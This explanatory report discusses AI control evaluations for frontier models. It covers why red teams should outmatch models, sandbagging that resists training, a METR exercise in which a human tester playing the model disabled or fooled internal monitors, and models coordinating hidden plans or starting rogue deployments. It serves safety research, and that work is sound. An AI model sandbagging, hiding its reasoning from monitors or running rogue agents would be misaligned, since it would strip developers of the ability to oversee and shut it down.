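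A model might attack so rarely that a limited test would miss it, even though an attack would be likely over a long deployment. UK AISI lists this as a related research problem. In a control evaluation, the red team can have the model attack in every run, but it then has to work out separately which tasks a patient attacker would choose.

### Why the red team should have the advantage

The second premise is the hardest to check. Redwood Research argues for it on the grounds that the red team has extra time, knowledge and practice. The team can run an attack hundreds of times, learn from the scorer which versions worked, and keep the best. A deployed model might have only one attempt before the developer shuts it down, and it may never find out how close a failed attack came to succeeding.

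Developers can add to this advantage. Shah and colleagues suggest giving testers full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosening the safeguards' thresholds to make the system easier to attack. In Control OSWorld, GPT-5.0-mini's catch rate was 25 percentage points higher at a 5% audit budget than at 1%. A developer who planned to use the 5% budget but based the safety case on the 1% figure would have that margin for attacks stronger than the red team's.

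An exercise inside Anthropic shows how such advantages affect how a test should be interpreted. In March 2026 METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, published the results of three weeks in which one of its staff took the place of the AI model and tried to get past some of the systems that monitor and secure Anthropic's internal agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says the tester disabled or fooled existing monitors "with modest effort".

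That result is weaker evidence against the safeguards than it looks on its own, because the tester could plan without being watched. METR believes that monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the tester's notes and brainstorming. A model has to do much of its planning in written reasoning that a monitor can read, so METR concludes that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

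This conclusion depends on models still needing to write out their reasoning to make difficult plans. METR has evidence that they needed to in early 2026. For example, the architecture of each participating company's most capable model prevented it from carrying out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. AISI has since warned that monitoring is becoming harder, which is a reason to check this again for each new model.

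Kaur shows that a test's value depends on how differently the red team performs against safe and unsafe systems, so a red team can be too strong as well as too weak. In the table, a safe protocol is one that would hold against the deployed model. The rates are invented, and the first and last rows come from Kaur's examples.

| Red team | Chance of beating an unsafe protocol | Chance of beating a safe protocol | Increase in the odds of safety after one failed campaign |
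|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 90% | 10% | 9 times |
| Too weak | 10% | 5% | 1.06 times |
| Too strong | 90% | 85% | 1.5 times |

A weak red team's failure is almost no evidence that a protocol is safe, because the team would probably have failed against an inadequate protocol too. An overly strong red team usually beats even adequate protocols, so a developer who required every protocol to withstand it would reject most of the adequate ones. For high-stakes uses, that mistake is safer than accepting an inadequate protocol, but the developer may lose a lot of useful work.

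### Why the red team might fall short

One objection is that the red team relies on the untrusted model to carry out its attacks, and the model may be sandbagging. More runs don't solve this because, as Kaur notes, when a model follows a single strategy throughout a test, it limits how much evaluators can learn from all the results together.

The red team can try to recover the hidden ability by training the model. A sandbagging model can resist reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, by never trying the actions that would earn the reward. Shah and colleagues think supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, is much harder to resist. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a capable model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the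 password, and sometimes restored abilities that the demonstrations did not cover. This is encouraging, but the researchers had built the concealment themselves, and a model with its own reasons to hide an ability might be harder to train.

UK AISI points out that fine-tuning may also teach the model new skills. The test would then measure a more dangerous attacker than the model the developer plans to deploy. AISI wants research on how to get a sandbagging model's best effort without teaching it new skills.

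A second objection is that a model's abilities may differ from people's. A red team could be better than the model overall and still miss attacks the model is unusually good at, especially if those attacks use methods no person would think of. Human demonstrations wouldn't help much, because people can't demonstrate a method they don't know.

There is evidence that the two profiles differ. METR found that agents used inside AI companies in early 2026 could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, mainly where the agents could easily check their progress. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. A sensible red team would therefore have people choose the strategy and models do the technical work. For now, that combination should be stronger than either alone, though there will be less reason for it as models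 become better strategists.

Past failures of testing are another reason for caution. Shah and colleagues recall a set of defences for image classifiers presented at a 2018 machine-learning conference. Within months, other researchers had designed better attacks that completely defeated six of the seven defences they examined and partly defeated the last. The original tests had not used strong enough attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that the results of current red-teaming can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use.

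A blue team can also make the red team look weak by defending only against attacks it has already seen. To detect this, researchers can keep some attacks hidden until the protocol is final, although a hidden attack that closely resembles the known ones is a poor test.

A model might also put more work into planning an attack than the red team does. A red team may have a dozen people and a few months, while a large company might run millions of agent tasks in the same time. The model could outwork the red team if even a small share of those tasks secretly went into planning an attack and copies of the model could pass their findings to one another. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, therefore want evaluators to test whether a model can disguise its reasoning, coordinate with other models and pursue the same hidden aim in different contexts.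 If it can do none of these, the red team is much more likely to keep its advantage.

The second premise seems reasonable for models that have to plan in readable text and are worse than experts at strategy, but it will become harder to defend. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from safeguards to become substantially harder to maintain once models surpass people in areas like software engineering and cybersecurity. Shah and colleagues think that control and inability arguments will probably not be enough for highly capable systems.

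### Stating the conditions and repeating the test

The third premise can fail because the test setting differs from the deployment, as the comparison of BashArena and LinuxArena showed. It can also fail because the tested safeguards are not running everywhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded its offline monitoring, which reviews agents' work after the fact, to "most other forms" of internal use of frontier agents. Before that, even a high catch rate would have applied to only part of the agents' work.

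The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar gap in safeguards against human misuse. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking of harmful requests and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Testing the filters as designed would not have revealed this.

Engineers handle changing conditions by rating equipment for a stated range. A lift, for example, has a maximum load that the manufacturer must test and the building's owner must respect. A developer could similarly rate a protocol by stating which models it covers, what kinds of task and access they may have, how many tasks they may run and how many flagged trajectories reviewers can read. The control evaluation would then test the least favourable combination within those limits, and any use outside them would need a new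 evaluation.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) applies a similar idea to models. It focuses mainly on Claude Opus 4 but states the conditions under which its argument would also cover a later model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

A developer also has to repeat the test as models improve, because a catch rate describes a particular attacker and monitor. Using a stronger agent with the same monitor in effect creates a new protocol to test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes an experiment measuring how detection changed with the relative strength of agent and monitor. Agents pursued a second task while working on ordinary ones, and another model tried to spot them.

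Full control evaluations take a lot of resources, so a developer could run one each time the effective computing power used in training grows fourfold, and require a safety margin large enough to cover the growth between evaluations. Less demanding capability tests, run more often, would reveal an unexpected jump. This schedule works only if danger grows fairly smoothly with the capabilities those tests measure.

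Delaney and colleagues instead propose that developers update the safety case whenever the model's means (its capabilities), motive (its inclination to do harm) or opportunity (what the safeguards allow) becomes more worrying, and report the update within 14 days. They also propose a quarterly report to catch small changes that add up. This approach suits internal use well, because companies often change the models they use internally without a clear new release.

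### Who recommends this evidence

Shah and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach, which includes control evaluations as evidence for a safety case. They want the evaluation's designers to justify which models they trust and what each team may do. They also acknowledge that safety cases for AI are at a very early stage, and that developers lack a well-developed method for turning stress tests into a number that clearly settles a deployment decision.

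Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend that US defence and intelligence agencies use control evaluations as one test of whether an AI system is "governable". Existing defence rules require AI systems to be governable, which means that the agency can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The agency would first run the evaluations in a controlled environment and then repeat them in realistic conditions, starting with low-stakes work and unclassified information.

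Pistillo and Stix also want agencies to set an acceptable failure rate before testing begins, along with the testers' experience, access and hours. Prototype contracts could include these expectations, and the agency would award the production contract only if the system met them. For some military uses, the acceptable rate might be 0%, which no number of runs without a failure can prove. Pistillo and Stix advise against treating the acceptable rate as a precise threshold. They think current science can identify only results that are clearly intolerable.

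Delaney and colleagues recommend that AI companies using their own models internally report the results of control evaluations, including how often models get past the safeguards. They cite ControlArena as one example. The reports would also include the monitors' catch rates and false-alarm rates, a technical annex with the prompts and scoring criteria, and the strongest arguments against the developer's own conclusion. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Both laws leave developers considerable freedom over what evidence to provide.

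Olmo and colleagues would add simulated control evaluations to risk assessments of frontier systems.

### What developers and evaluators do now

Anthropic already produces evidence of this kind. According to Delaney and colleagues, the company deliberately trains misaligned models, including overt saboteurs and deceptive ones, and checks whether its monitoring and other safeguards detect them. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on evaluations of the company's automated monitoring and on its effectiveness.

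Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers monitoring evaluations, as part of a structured argument with eight main claims. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe misalignment that pervasively affects a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Claim 6 is that, if a model did have such misalignment, catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic is therefore more confident that it has not built such a model than that its safeguards would contain one. In Balesni and colleagues' formula, the low risk comes more from the second probability than from the third, which a control evaluation measures.

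OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes using alignment testing, sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring together. A control evaluation could test how well these measures work together against a hostile model, which a description alone cannot establish.

Outside evaluators have started to assess the same questions across companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and draws partly on the red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. This conclusion is useful to someone deciding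 on deployment because it shows that the safety judgement depends on the company's willingness to investigate and shut down rogue agents.

Evaluators do not always have this much access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's August report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it made no redactions. Reviewers who work only from a report can check its reasoning, but they can't run new attacks or confirm that the monitoring covers the agents it is supposed to cover.

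*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would assess how companies monitor their internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment, and would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The chief executives of frontier AI companies have recently committed to hosting such assessments.
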